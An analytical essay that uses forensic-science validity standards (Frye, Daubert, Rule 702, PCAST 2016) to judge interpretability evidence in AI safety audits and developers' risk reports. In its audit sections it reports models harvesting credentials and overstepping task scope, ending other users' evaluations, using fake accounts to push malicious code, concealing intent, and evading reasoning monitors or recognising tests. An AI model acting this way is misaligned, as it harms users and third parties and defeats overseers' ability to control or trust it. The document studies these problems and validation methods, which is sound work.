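# Forensic-science validity standards as a precedent for interpretability evidence in AI audits

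## Expert evidence, forensic comparison and model interpretability

Forensic feature comparison is the practice of judging whether two traces, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one from a suspect, came from the same source. American courts have relied on it for more than a century, mostly trusting the judgment of experienced examiners. National scientific bodies have spelled out what a method must demonstrate before it should be trusted only since about 2009. Interpretability is a much younger field that studies the internal workings of AI models to explain or predict their behavior. Developers and outside auditors now offer its findings as evidence about whether a model is safe. The forensic standards may be a useful precedent for judging that evidence, since in both fields a specialist reports a pattern to a decision-maker who cannot independently assess how strong the evidence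 is.

Stephan Cowans went to prison for shooting a Boston police officer after two fingerprint experts testified that the gunman's thumbprint was "unique and identical". He served more than five years before DNA tests on several items of evidence excluded him. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), includes the case. The jurors knew how sure the experts were, but could not have known how often fingerprint examiners are wrong when they are that sure, because the first study properly designed to measure this came out in 2011.

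An AI developer can run into the same difficulty, though the worry is a missed detection rather than a false alarm like the thumbprint. Suppose a safety team builds a detector that scores a model's internal activity for deception. The score never crosses the alarm threshold in ten thousand test conversations, and the team reports that it found no sign of deception. The executives who must approve the release cannot tell from this report whether the detector catches nine deceptions in ten or one in ten. The team cannot tell either if nobody has tried the detector on a model known to be deceiving.

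Lay people can weigh some evidence for themselves. PCAST observed that if police find half of a torn ransom note at the scene and the matching half in the defendant's home, jurors know from ordinary life how unlikely such a fit is. But if an expert testifies that a stretch of a particular gene is exactly 174 units long in two DNA samples, the match sounds impressive but has almost no value as evidence, because more than 99.9 percent of people have a fragment of that length.

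People overestimate the accuracy of forensic methods when they have to guess. Mock jurors in one experiment that PCAST describes thought that a fingerprint examiner would wrongly link two people's prints about once in 5.5 million comparisons, whereas the FBI's own studies suggest a rate of roughly one in several hundred. In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (2018), the law professor Jonathan Koehler reported a survey of 322 Americans eligible for jury service. More than four in five believed that decades of scientific tests give a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that courts admit, but no such body of tests exists.

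### Comparing a fingerprint and a cartridge case

A fingerprint examiner usually starts with a latent print, the impression that an unknown person left on an object. It is often partial or smudged. The examiner compares it with known prints, which police take under controlled conditions, for instance at an arrest. If there is no suspect, a computer first searches a database and returns a list of similar prints, but a person makes the final comparison.

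The examiner works through three levels of detail. The first is the overall flow of the ridges, in loops and whorls, which is common to many people and so can rule a source out but not identify one. The second is the paths of individual ridges, with their forks and dots, which can support an identification. The third and finest level includes ridge edges and pores. The examiner then reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, and in many laboratories a second examiner checks the identifications.

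Fingerprint examiners differ on how much similarity is enough, according to a 2012 expert group that PCAST quotes. Some look for a set number of relatively rare shared features, perhaps eight or twelve, while others use no number. Some exclude a print on a single difference that distortion cannot explain, while others discount differences if there are enough similarities.

When a gun fires, small irregularities in its metal parts, left by manufacture and wear, scratch and dent the cartridge case. An examiner test-fires the suspect gun and compares the new case with the one from the scene under a microscope. The examiner first compares features fixed by the gun's design and eliminates the gun if they differ. If they agree, the examiner compares the fine marks that may be particular to one weapon.

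The examiners' professional association lets its members declare a common origin when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". In effect, it defines sufficient agreement as agreement that convinces the examiner that a different origin is extremely unlikely. PCAST called this definition circular, and that seems right.

PCAST calls methods of this type subjective, meaning that important steps depend on human judgment about which features to select and when two patterns are alike enough. An objective method defines each step in such detail that a machine, or a person using little or no judgment, could carry it out. DNA analysis of a sample from one person comes close. An examiner using a subjective method may well be right nearly every time, but nobody can establish that by reading the procedure.

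### From Frye to Rule 702

The first American test for such evidence came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington considered a device that was supposed to detect lies through changes in blood pressure. The court refused to admit the results, holding that a scientific technique must first have won "general acceptance" in its field. Federal and state courts widely adopted this standard, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a guide for federal judges.

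Under *Frye*, a judge mainly had to find out what the specialists thought, so the result depended heavily on who counted as a specialist. PCAST pointed out that the *Frye* court had looked to physiologists and psychologists rather than the people who operated lie detectors.

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. Rule 702, on expert witnesses, did not mention general acceptance, and courts disagreed for nearly two decades over whether the older general acceptance test had survived. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, and the trial court had excluded their experts' testimony because the field did not generally accept their methods of proving causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the sole test. Trial judges had to act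 as gatekeepers and decide for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable.

The Court offered five factors to help them:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how practitioners use it;
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

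The list of factors is open-ended, and no single factor is decisive. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that the ruling made judges into "amateur scientists". When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges applied the new test and again excluded the plaintiffs' experts, because the court had been given only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

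*Daubert* concerned scientific testimony, so experts could try to avoid its reliability requirement by describing their work as a craft. *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) largely ended that. A tyre specialist had devised a four-factor test and wanted to use it to testify that a defect had caused a blowout. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony and ruled that judges' duty to check reliability covers all expert testimony, whether it is based on science, technical knowledge or experience. Judges may use any, all or none of the *Daubert* factors, depending on the subject, but they must make sure that the expert applies "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as practitioners do in their ordinary work.

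That phrase sets a lower standard than it seems to if measuring errors has never been part of a field's ordinary work. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), the Supreme Court also has not directly said which factors should govern a technical method that does not claim to be scientific.

Amendments in 2000 wrote these decisions into the rule, and another took effect in December 2023. As it now stands, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) allows a qualified witness to give an expert opinion if the side offering it shows the court that four things are "more likely than not":

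- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it is "the product of reliable principles and methods";
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case at hand.

The wording in Rule 702 on the burden and standard of proof dates from 2023. The rule binds federal courts. When PCAST wrote its report, more than half of the states had similar rules, and the rest still used *Frye* or some version of it.

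A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover AI output that a party offers in place of an expert's opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that the federal advisory committee on evidence rules had decided not to advance it.

### The reviews of 2009 and 2016

DNA analysis exposed weaknesses in older forensic methods, but it was also unreliable at first. When courts first heard DNA evidence in the late 1980s, many people thought it was infallible, even though laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding when two profiles matched. After a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence in 1989, scientists from inside and outside forensics developed reliable methods, and DNA could then be used to check the results of other forensic methods. PCAST reported that by 2016 DNA had exonerated 342 convicted people, and that roughly half of those cases had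 involved expert testimony based on untested methods or invalid claims of accuracy.

Those exonerations, and the FBI's mistaken fingerprint identification of an American lawyer after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, led Congress to request a formal review. The National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that conducts studies, began work in 2006. Its committee of scientists, statisticians, judges and other scholars published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009. According to the National Academies' summary, the report's main conclusion was that no method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one specific person or source consistently and with high certainty. For most of the other methods, the studies needed to test this did not exist, and the committee did not find that the other methods failed.

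In 2015 President Barack Obama asked PCAST, an advisory group of leading scientists and engineers, what more could be done on the scientific side. The geneticist Eric Lander chaired the working group. Koehler notes that none of the report's authors had sat on the 2009 committee, and that nine current or former federal judges were among the advisers. The White House (2016) released the report on 20 September 2016.

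PCAST concluded that nobody had clearly stated what makes a forensic method scientifically valid or checked each method against such a standard. It tied its own standard to the wording of Rule 702. *Foundational validity* corresponds to "reliable principles and methods" in part (c), and *validity as applied* corresponds to their reliable application in part (d). PCAST judged that several methods in regular use lacked foundational validity. It left decisions about admissibility to the courts.

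### How researchers look inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of computation that alter them. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the layers carry out. The model's abilities emerge from training, often in forms that people would not expect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that learned to do a kind of clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. It also mentions image models that recognised a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. Anyone who looked only at the models' correct answers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the models reached them.

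Researchers can start with a concept, such as deception, and search the activations for something that corresponds to it. Or they can divide the network into parts without deciding in advance what to look for, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

**Probes** start from the concept. Researchers collect examples that have the property and examples that lack it, say honest and deceptive answers, run them through the model and record the activations at some layer. They then fit a simple classifier to the recordings. For a list of activations *h*, a typical probe computes

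score = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the fitting, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output is a number, and the arithmetic leaves no room for opinion. The judgment comes earlier and later. Somebody has to decide what counts as deception, write or choose the examples, pick the layer and set the score at which the alarm goes off. That last choice resembles the fingerprint examiner's eight or twelve shared features, with the difference that a probe's threshold is at least written down.

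Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causes. A probe trained to detect deception may instead detect hesitation if the deceptive examples in its training data are also more hesitant in tone.

**Sparse autoencoders** take the network apart. The obvious parts to examine are single neurons, but a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-describes the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at any moment. In its basic form it computes feature strengths *f* from the activations, rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from those strengths, and learns by minimising

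‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. Researchers choose λ and the number of features, and different choices divide the same activity into different features. Any activity that the reconstruction misses is not represented in the features.

The output is a list of numbered features, each with a strength for each piece of text. To give a feature meaning, a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a short label, such as "statements meant to mislead". Researchers can test a label by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Even a label that passes this test describes only what activates the feature, and Sharkey and colleagues treat a component's effect on the rest of the computation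 as a separate thing to explain. A feature labelled "deception" might be active because the model is deceiving someone or because it is processing a novel about a swindler.

**Steering and ablation** address the causal question by changing the model's internals. To steer a model, researchers add a chosen direction *v* to its activations *h* while it runs, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. To ablate, they set a component to zero or to its average value, or subtract the part of *h* that lies along *v*. The result is the difference in the model's behaviour with and without the change, for example in how often it lies in a fixed set of test scenarios.

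If removing a direction from a model's activations stops the model from lying, that is better evidence that the direction contributes to lying than a correlation would be, although a large enough intervention can force a model into states it would never reach by itself. A null result is weaker evidence, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for what was removed. People choose the direction, the strength of the intervention and the test scenarios, and a person or another model has to decide which replies count as lies.

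**Tools that describe internal activity in words** come closest to giving answers that a non-specialist could read. The logit lens, an early and simple example, applies the model's final step to activations from a middle layer and lists the words ranked most likely at that point in the computation. More ambitious tools feed the activations into a second language model trained to summarise them or answer questions about them. An auditor can ask whether the first model is hiding a goal and get a reply in ordinary sentences.

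Nearly all the judgment now happens inside the second model. Its reply may reflect the activations or may be a plausible guess based on what it can infer about the conversation, and the two can read exactly alike. These tools also fit awkwardly into PCAST's categories. PCAST counted a method as objective if its steps were so well defined that a machine could perform them. A machine does perform the steps here, but nobody has defined them, so in practice the method is much closer to an examiner's comparison under a microscope than to single-source DNA analysis.

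### What an AI audit is

In an AI audit, auditors examine an AI system, and often its developer's safety procedures, against stated questions or requirements. The auditors may be the developer's own staff, an outside company or a government body. They write a report that someone else will rely on, for example to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or investigate further.

Much of an audit involves giving the model tasks and studying what it does. An interpretability finding also draws on the model's activations or weights, so auditors need access to the model itself, not just its replies, to produce one. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals and judged that the field still had considerable progress to make on most of them. Rule 702 applies only in court, so how much proof an auditor must give that a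 probe or a feature label is accurate depends on whoever commissions the audit, or on a regulator if one has set terms.

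## How interpretability findings are used in audits and regulation

AI developers publish two kinds of document that can contain interpretability findings. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its results in pre-release tests. A risk report covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, and rates how likely its AI is to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes both. Its 2026 documents rely mainly on behavioural tests and on judgments about what the models can and cannot do, and use interpretability findings as a small part of the supporting evidence.

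### Leads, corroboration and release

An auditor can use an internal finding to decide where to look. Suppose a tool flags 50 transcripts out of 100,000 because a feature labelled "concealment" was active in them. Someone spends a day reading all 50 and finds 45 harmless transcripts and five real cases. The flags were useful even though 90% of them were wrong, and the auditor didn't have to trust them because each one could be checked by reading the transcript.

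Corroboration, in which the auditor has already seen the model do something wrong and examines its internal activity to find out why, needs a more accurate method. Evidence that the model was deceptive rather than mistaken may change what the developer does next. But the finding helps distinguish the two only if the same tool would have given a different result for a mistake.

A finding needs the strongest evidence behind it when a developer uses it to support a release. People usually investigate a *warning finding*, which reports signs of a problem, before acting on it. They rarely investigate a *clearing finding*, which reports that no such signs were found, so if the method missed a problem, the finding stays on record as evidence of safety. The value of a clearing finding depends on the method's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it detects.

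### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used internal evidence as corroboration in its work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to certain customers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the system card, describes episodes in which the model went much too far to finish a task. It searched the memory of running processes and obtained credentials for messaging, source control and Anthropic's own programming interface. It posted confidential code on a public page against the user's intent. When someone asked it to end one evaluation, it ended every user's evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

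From the outside, an episode like this could look either clumsy or calculated. To find out which it was, Anthropic's researchers used dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and activation verbalizers, which describe a model's internal activity in words. They found that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the episodes. In some cases the model's visible reasoning mentioned neither, so someone reading only the transcript would have missed this.

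The known weaknesses of both tools matter here because text about hunting for passwords could by itself activate a "concealment" feature or lead a verbalizer to guess concealment. It would help a great deal to know how often the same features are active when the model handles the same obstacles openly.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively obscured what they were doing. But it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. That position is consistent with the internal findings, since features that are active during a few reckless episodes reveal little about whether a model has stable goals.

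METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their safety, published a similar example in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report came out of a voluntary pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and covered the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally. In the example, interpretability evidence supported a finding of deception that was based on the model's behaviour. In both examples, the behavioural evidence came first, and an auditor without interpretability tools would still have known that something was wrong.

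### A page in the February risk report

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses interpretability to support its conclusion that the risk of sabotage by the company's models is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic defined sabotage as a model with access to an organisation's systems tampering with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Altering the results of safety research would be an example.

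The argument has four parts. Anthropic had little reason to expect dangerous goals, given its experience with earlier models and its knowledge of the training process. Its alignment assessment, the tests and investigations it runs before release, found none. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not have undermined that assessment. And the model had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to carry out long tasks by itself.

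The assessment depends heavily on whether the model could have undermined it, because a model able to fool the tests would also have passed them. Anthropic argued under seven headings that the model could not have done so. These include the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with *known-answer models*, which researchers train to have a hidden behaviour or goal so that they can score an audit against the truth. Another of the seven sections, "Exploratory interpretability investigations", takes up about a page of the report, which is more than a hundred pages long. Anthropic used the same heading to support the same claim in a separate report on sabotage by this model.

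"Exploratory" seems a fair description of how much the company wanted readers to rely on that page. Without it, six other supports would remain, but most of them depend on what the model does or writes during testing, and the question was whether the model could manipulate exactly that. Only the interpretability work on the list looks at the model's internal activity, so it would be useful to know how often such work detects a deceptive model.

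METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment as a whole, which may be lower if the model can tell it is being tested. METR still agreed in March that the risk was very low, though it called several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the weeks in which people had used Opus 4.6 without a major incident. People deciding whether to release a model do not yet have that kind of evidence.

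METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already warned that misaligned reasoning could go undetected by the evaluations Anthropic relied on.

### METR's review of the August risk report

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more elaborate argument, but much of it depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, Anthropic's term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on to assess and restrain it. The fact that nobody has observed severe misalignment is decent evidence that there is not much of it if models lack this ability, but means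 little if they have it.

Anthropic conceded that this could go wrong. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. In February, one heading in the main argument mentioned interpretability. None does now, although the alignment assessment may still include interpretability work.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They accepted as their best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

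Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's methods, because they were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

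The reviewers were persuaded by an argument from limited capability rather than by interpretability evidence. That argument does not require looking inside a model, and it weakens as models become more capable. If it fails, developers will need better evidence about what their models are inclined to do, and the reviewers did not think Anthropic had enough of that evidence.

METR had once before accepted a conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risk that AI automates research and development and speeds it up dangerously. Anthropic had rated this risk very low, partly because of a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Forensic researchers have a closely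 related dispute over how to count an examiner's inconclusive answers. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

The terms of access limit how much an outside reviewer can check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

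METR had greater access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The reason is understandable, but the redactions leave outside scientists to take METR's interpretation largely on trust, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

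### Why behavioural tests are no longer enough

Behavioural tests can show how a model will act in use only if the model acts the same way when it is not being tested. That assumption has become harder to defend.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the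 models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

More tests of the same type cannot easily settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in tests. Internal evidence might settle it. Researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to being in a test, remove it, and check whether the good behaviour persists. The result would be only as reliable as their grounds for thinking they had found the right direction and had not damaged something else.

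Auditors have also relied on a model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, but models now write out less of it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company acknowledged that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and said this was unintentional. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

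AISI has tracked this in its tests of new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of their measures is the hardest mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

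Internal evidence becomes more attractive as models write out less of their reasoning, because they still have to compute their answers internally. But a greater need for this evidence does not make it more accurate. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cautions that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

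### What rules and commitments require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models promise to evaluate them rigorously. Their evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which is fairly close to what PCAST asked of forensic methods. The code's examples of evaluation methods are mostly behavioural, such as benchmarks and adversarial testing. It does not require interpretability or set a maximum error rate for methods.

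California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. As enacted, the act lets developers choose their methods and does not require interpretability evidence, error rates for any method, or an independent audit.

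These legal duties are also partly separate from the risk reports in which Anthropic presents its interpretability findings, which it publishes under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In the February edition, Anthropic explained that the reports may meet some regulatory requirements but are not meant to cover them all, and that it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that its compliance framework is weaker than its own policy and contains no binding provisions on models used internally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The company can drop the interpretability page from its next risk report without breaking either SB 53 or the EU code.

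In the United States, the next requirements will probably come from a voluntary agreement. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

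It is unclear what those auditors will be able to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving an OpenAI model, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too.

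A probe finding that clears a model, such as "We found no sign of deception," is hard to prove wrong. An auditor could check a claim that the probe detects 90 percent of deceptive answers on a stated set of known-answer models and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and it is not yet settled whether they will require such claims.

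## Foundational validity: what the 2016 report required and found

An auditor who reports how often a probe catches deceptive answers, and how often it flags honest ones, is giving the two figures that PCAST wanted for every forensic method. PCAST called a method foundationally valid if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that researchers have measured and that suit its intended use. Each word has its own meaning:

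- A method is repeatable if an examiner who analyses samples from the same sources again reaches the same result, with a known probability.
- It is reproducible if different examiners who analyse the same samples reach the same result, with a known probability.
- It is accurate if examiners reach the right result, with known probabilities, both for samples that share a source and for samples that do not.

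PCAST required a method's error rate to be measured but set no maximum, because the tolerable rate depends on the use. Without a measured rate, it argued, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike has no value as evidence, however alike they look.

Agreement among examiners does not establish accuracy, because a whole profession could learn to treat a common mark as rare and its members would then all make the same mistake. Studies of accuracy also need to measure both false matches and missed matches, as the research on hair comparison shows. When the Justice Department defended microscopic hair comparison in 2016, it relied mainly on a 1974 study in which one examiner compared head hairs from 100 people. Out of 370,230 comparisons, the examiner found only nine pairs indistinguishable, or fewer than 1 in 40,000. But the study looked only for matches between different people. In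 1990 two scientists at a Canadian police laboratory ran a similar study that also included hairs from the same person. Their examiners declared no false matches, but of the 15 same-person pairs, both examiners recognised only two.

An examiner can have a low false-positive rate simply because they rarely declare a match. Likewise, a deception probe can have a low false-positive rate because its threshold is set too high.

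### Checking the steps or checking the answers

If a method is objective, researchers can test each of its steps separately. In DNA analysis of a sample from one person, for example, the features are fixed in advance as the lengths of DNA fragments at 13 places in the genome, called loci. A machine measures each length with a standard deviation of about 0.05 base pairs. The measurement would have to be off by half a base pair, or ten standard deviations, for the machine to misread the length by one base pair. Two profiles match if all their lengths are the same.

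The last step is to calculate how often two people would match by chance. Everyone carries two variants at each locus, one from each parent. If the variants have frequencies *p* and *q* in the population, a fraction 2*pq* of people carry that pair (or *p*² if both variants are the same). With frequencies of 10 and 20 percent, that is 4 percent of people, or 1 in 25. Multiplying across three such loci gives 1 in 15,625, and the full set typically gives less than 1 in 10 billion for people who are not close relatives. Multiplying assumes the loci are independent, which is not quite true, but geneticists can study the size of that error as well. The FBI took its frequencies from about 200 unrelated people in each of six population groups.

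Researchers cannot test the parts of a fingerprint examiner's work separately like this, because examiners apply different standards and nobody has a table of how common each combination of ridges is. They can only measure how accurate the answers are. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners many separate comparisons whose true answers are known, and count how often the examiners are wrong. This doesn't show why an examiner went wrong. White-box studies, which look at how examiners decide, can help explain the errors, but they don't replace black-box studies.

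The calculation behind a probe's score is as well defined as the steps of DNA analysis. But it includes no equivalent of the table of variant frequencies, so auditors can't tell from the calculation how often an honest model would produce the same score. They would have to measure that by testing the probe on cases with known answers, as they would for a fingerprint examiner.

### Six criteria for a validation study

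Any field can set its practitioners an easy test, so PCAST listed six criteria that validation studies must meet.

A study needs many examiners and many samples, and the samples must resemble real evidence in quality and come from the relevant population. An error rate measured on clean, complete fingerprints is a poor guide to the error rate on smudged, partial ones. Sample size matters because examiners who make no mistakes in a study may still make them in casework. If they make no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the highest plausible error rate *p*, by the usual 95 percent convention, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That is 3 percent for 100 tests and 26 percent for 10. PCAST wanted juries to hear this upper bound as well as the observed rate.

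The 2016 report required blinding, meaning that neither the examiners nor the people they interact with know the correct answers. The examiner in the 1974 hair study knew that the hairs being compared came from different people, which gave the examiner a reason to look for differences.

The 2016 report required researchers to fix a study's design in advance and not change the protocol or analysis after seeing the results. In a 1978 hair study, three trainees each looked for matches to one hair among hairs from 100 people. They declared six matches, of which three were wrong, all by the same trainee. He then looked again, consulted colleagues and withdrew one of the three. Two experienced examiners each eliminated a different one of his two remaining mistakes. In its summary, the Justice Department attributed only one error to him.

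People or organisations with no stake in the outcome should conduct or oversee the study. PCAST compared this to drug trials, which manufacturers pay for but independent physicians carry out.

**Open data.** Other scientists must be able to examine the data, software and results. This was one reason PCAST would not accept commercial proficiency tests, which laboratories use to check their staff, as proof of validity. The testing companies did not routinely publish the test problems, and the president of the leading company had said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

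**Several studies.** Separate groups must reach similar conclusions.

### Seven methods

The council compiled a list of 2,019 papers and reviewed the relevant ones. For hair it examined only the studies that the Justice Department had cited. Its verdicts in 2016 were:

| Method | Type | Properly designed black-box studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Objective | Not needed | Valid |
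| DNA from complex mixtures | Subjective, or objective with newer software | None for the subjective method | Subjective method not valid; some software valid within a limited range |
| Fingerprints | Subjective | Two | Valid, with a substantial false positive rate |
| Firearms | Subjective | One | Falls short |
| Bitemarks | Subjective | None | Far from valid |
| Footwear, linking a print to one particular shoe | Subjective | None | Not valid |
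| Hair under the microscope | Subjective | None | Cited studies do not show validity |

DNA analysis easily met the standard for validity, but laboratories can still make mistakes. Mix-ups and contamination may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. German investigators spent years looking for a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes in three countries, including six murder scenes, before learning that a worker at the factory that made their swabs had contaminated them.

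Complex mixtures, which contain DNA from more than two people, are hard to interpret because fragments from different people overlap and some fail to show up at all. Examiners used a statistic called the combined probability of inclusion, the share of the population who could not be ruled out as contributors, but they had to judge which fragments to include. At a 2003 double-murder trial in Virginia that ended in a death sentence, the prosecutor put the odds of a chance match at 1 in 1.1 billion, but a later paper made a reasonable case for 1 in 2. When researchers gave 19 experts the same profiles from an invented robbery, one excluded the suspect, others called the evidence inconclusive, and one reported a match with a chance probability of about 1 in 209 million.

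Texas found in 2015 that its own figures were just as unstable. Prosecutors had asked for recalculations because of a minor database correction, and in one case the odds went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. The difference arose because laboratories had changed how they applied the statistic, not because of the correction. PCAST rejected the subjective approach to DNA mixtures and accepted some newer software for mixtures of three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA.

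### Two fingerprint studies

A 2011 FBI Laboratory study was the first to measure fingerprint examiners' accuracy properly. Its researchers assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same source and 224 from different sources. To make the different-source pairs difficult, they searched a database of 58 million prints and chose among the closest hits. Each of 169 examiners judged 100 pairs. They made six false identifications in 3,628 conclusive examinations of different-source pairs, a rate of 1 in 604, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. They correctly identified 92.5 percent of same-source samples.

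About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again. Between 85 and 90 percent of their conclusive decisions stayed the same. The researchers had returned four of the false identifications to the examiners who had made them, and nobody repeated the mistake. That suggests an independent second check would catch many such errors, though PCAST noted that nobody had measured how much it would lower the error rate.

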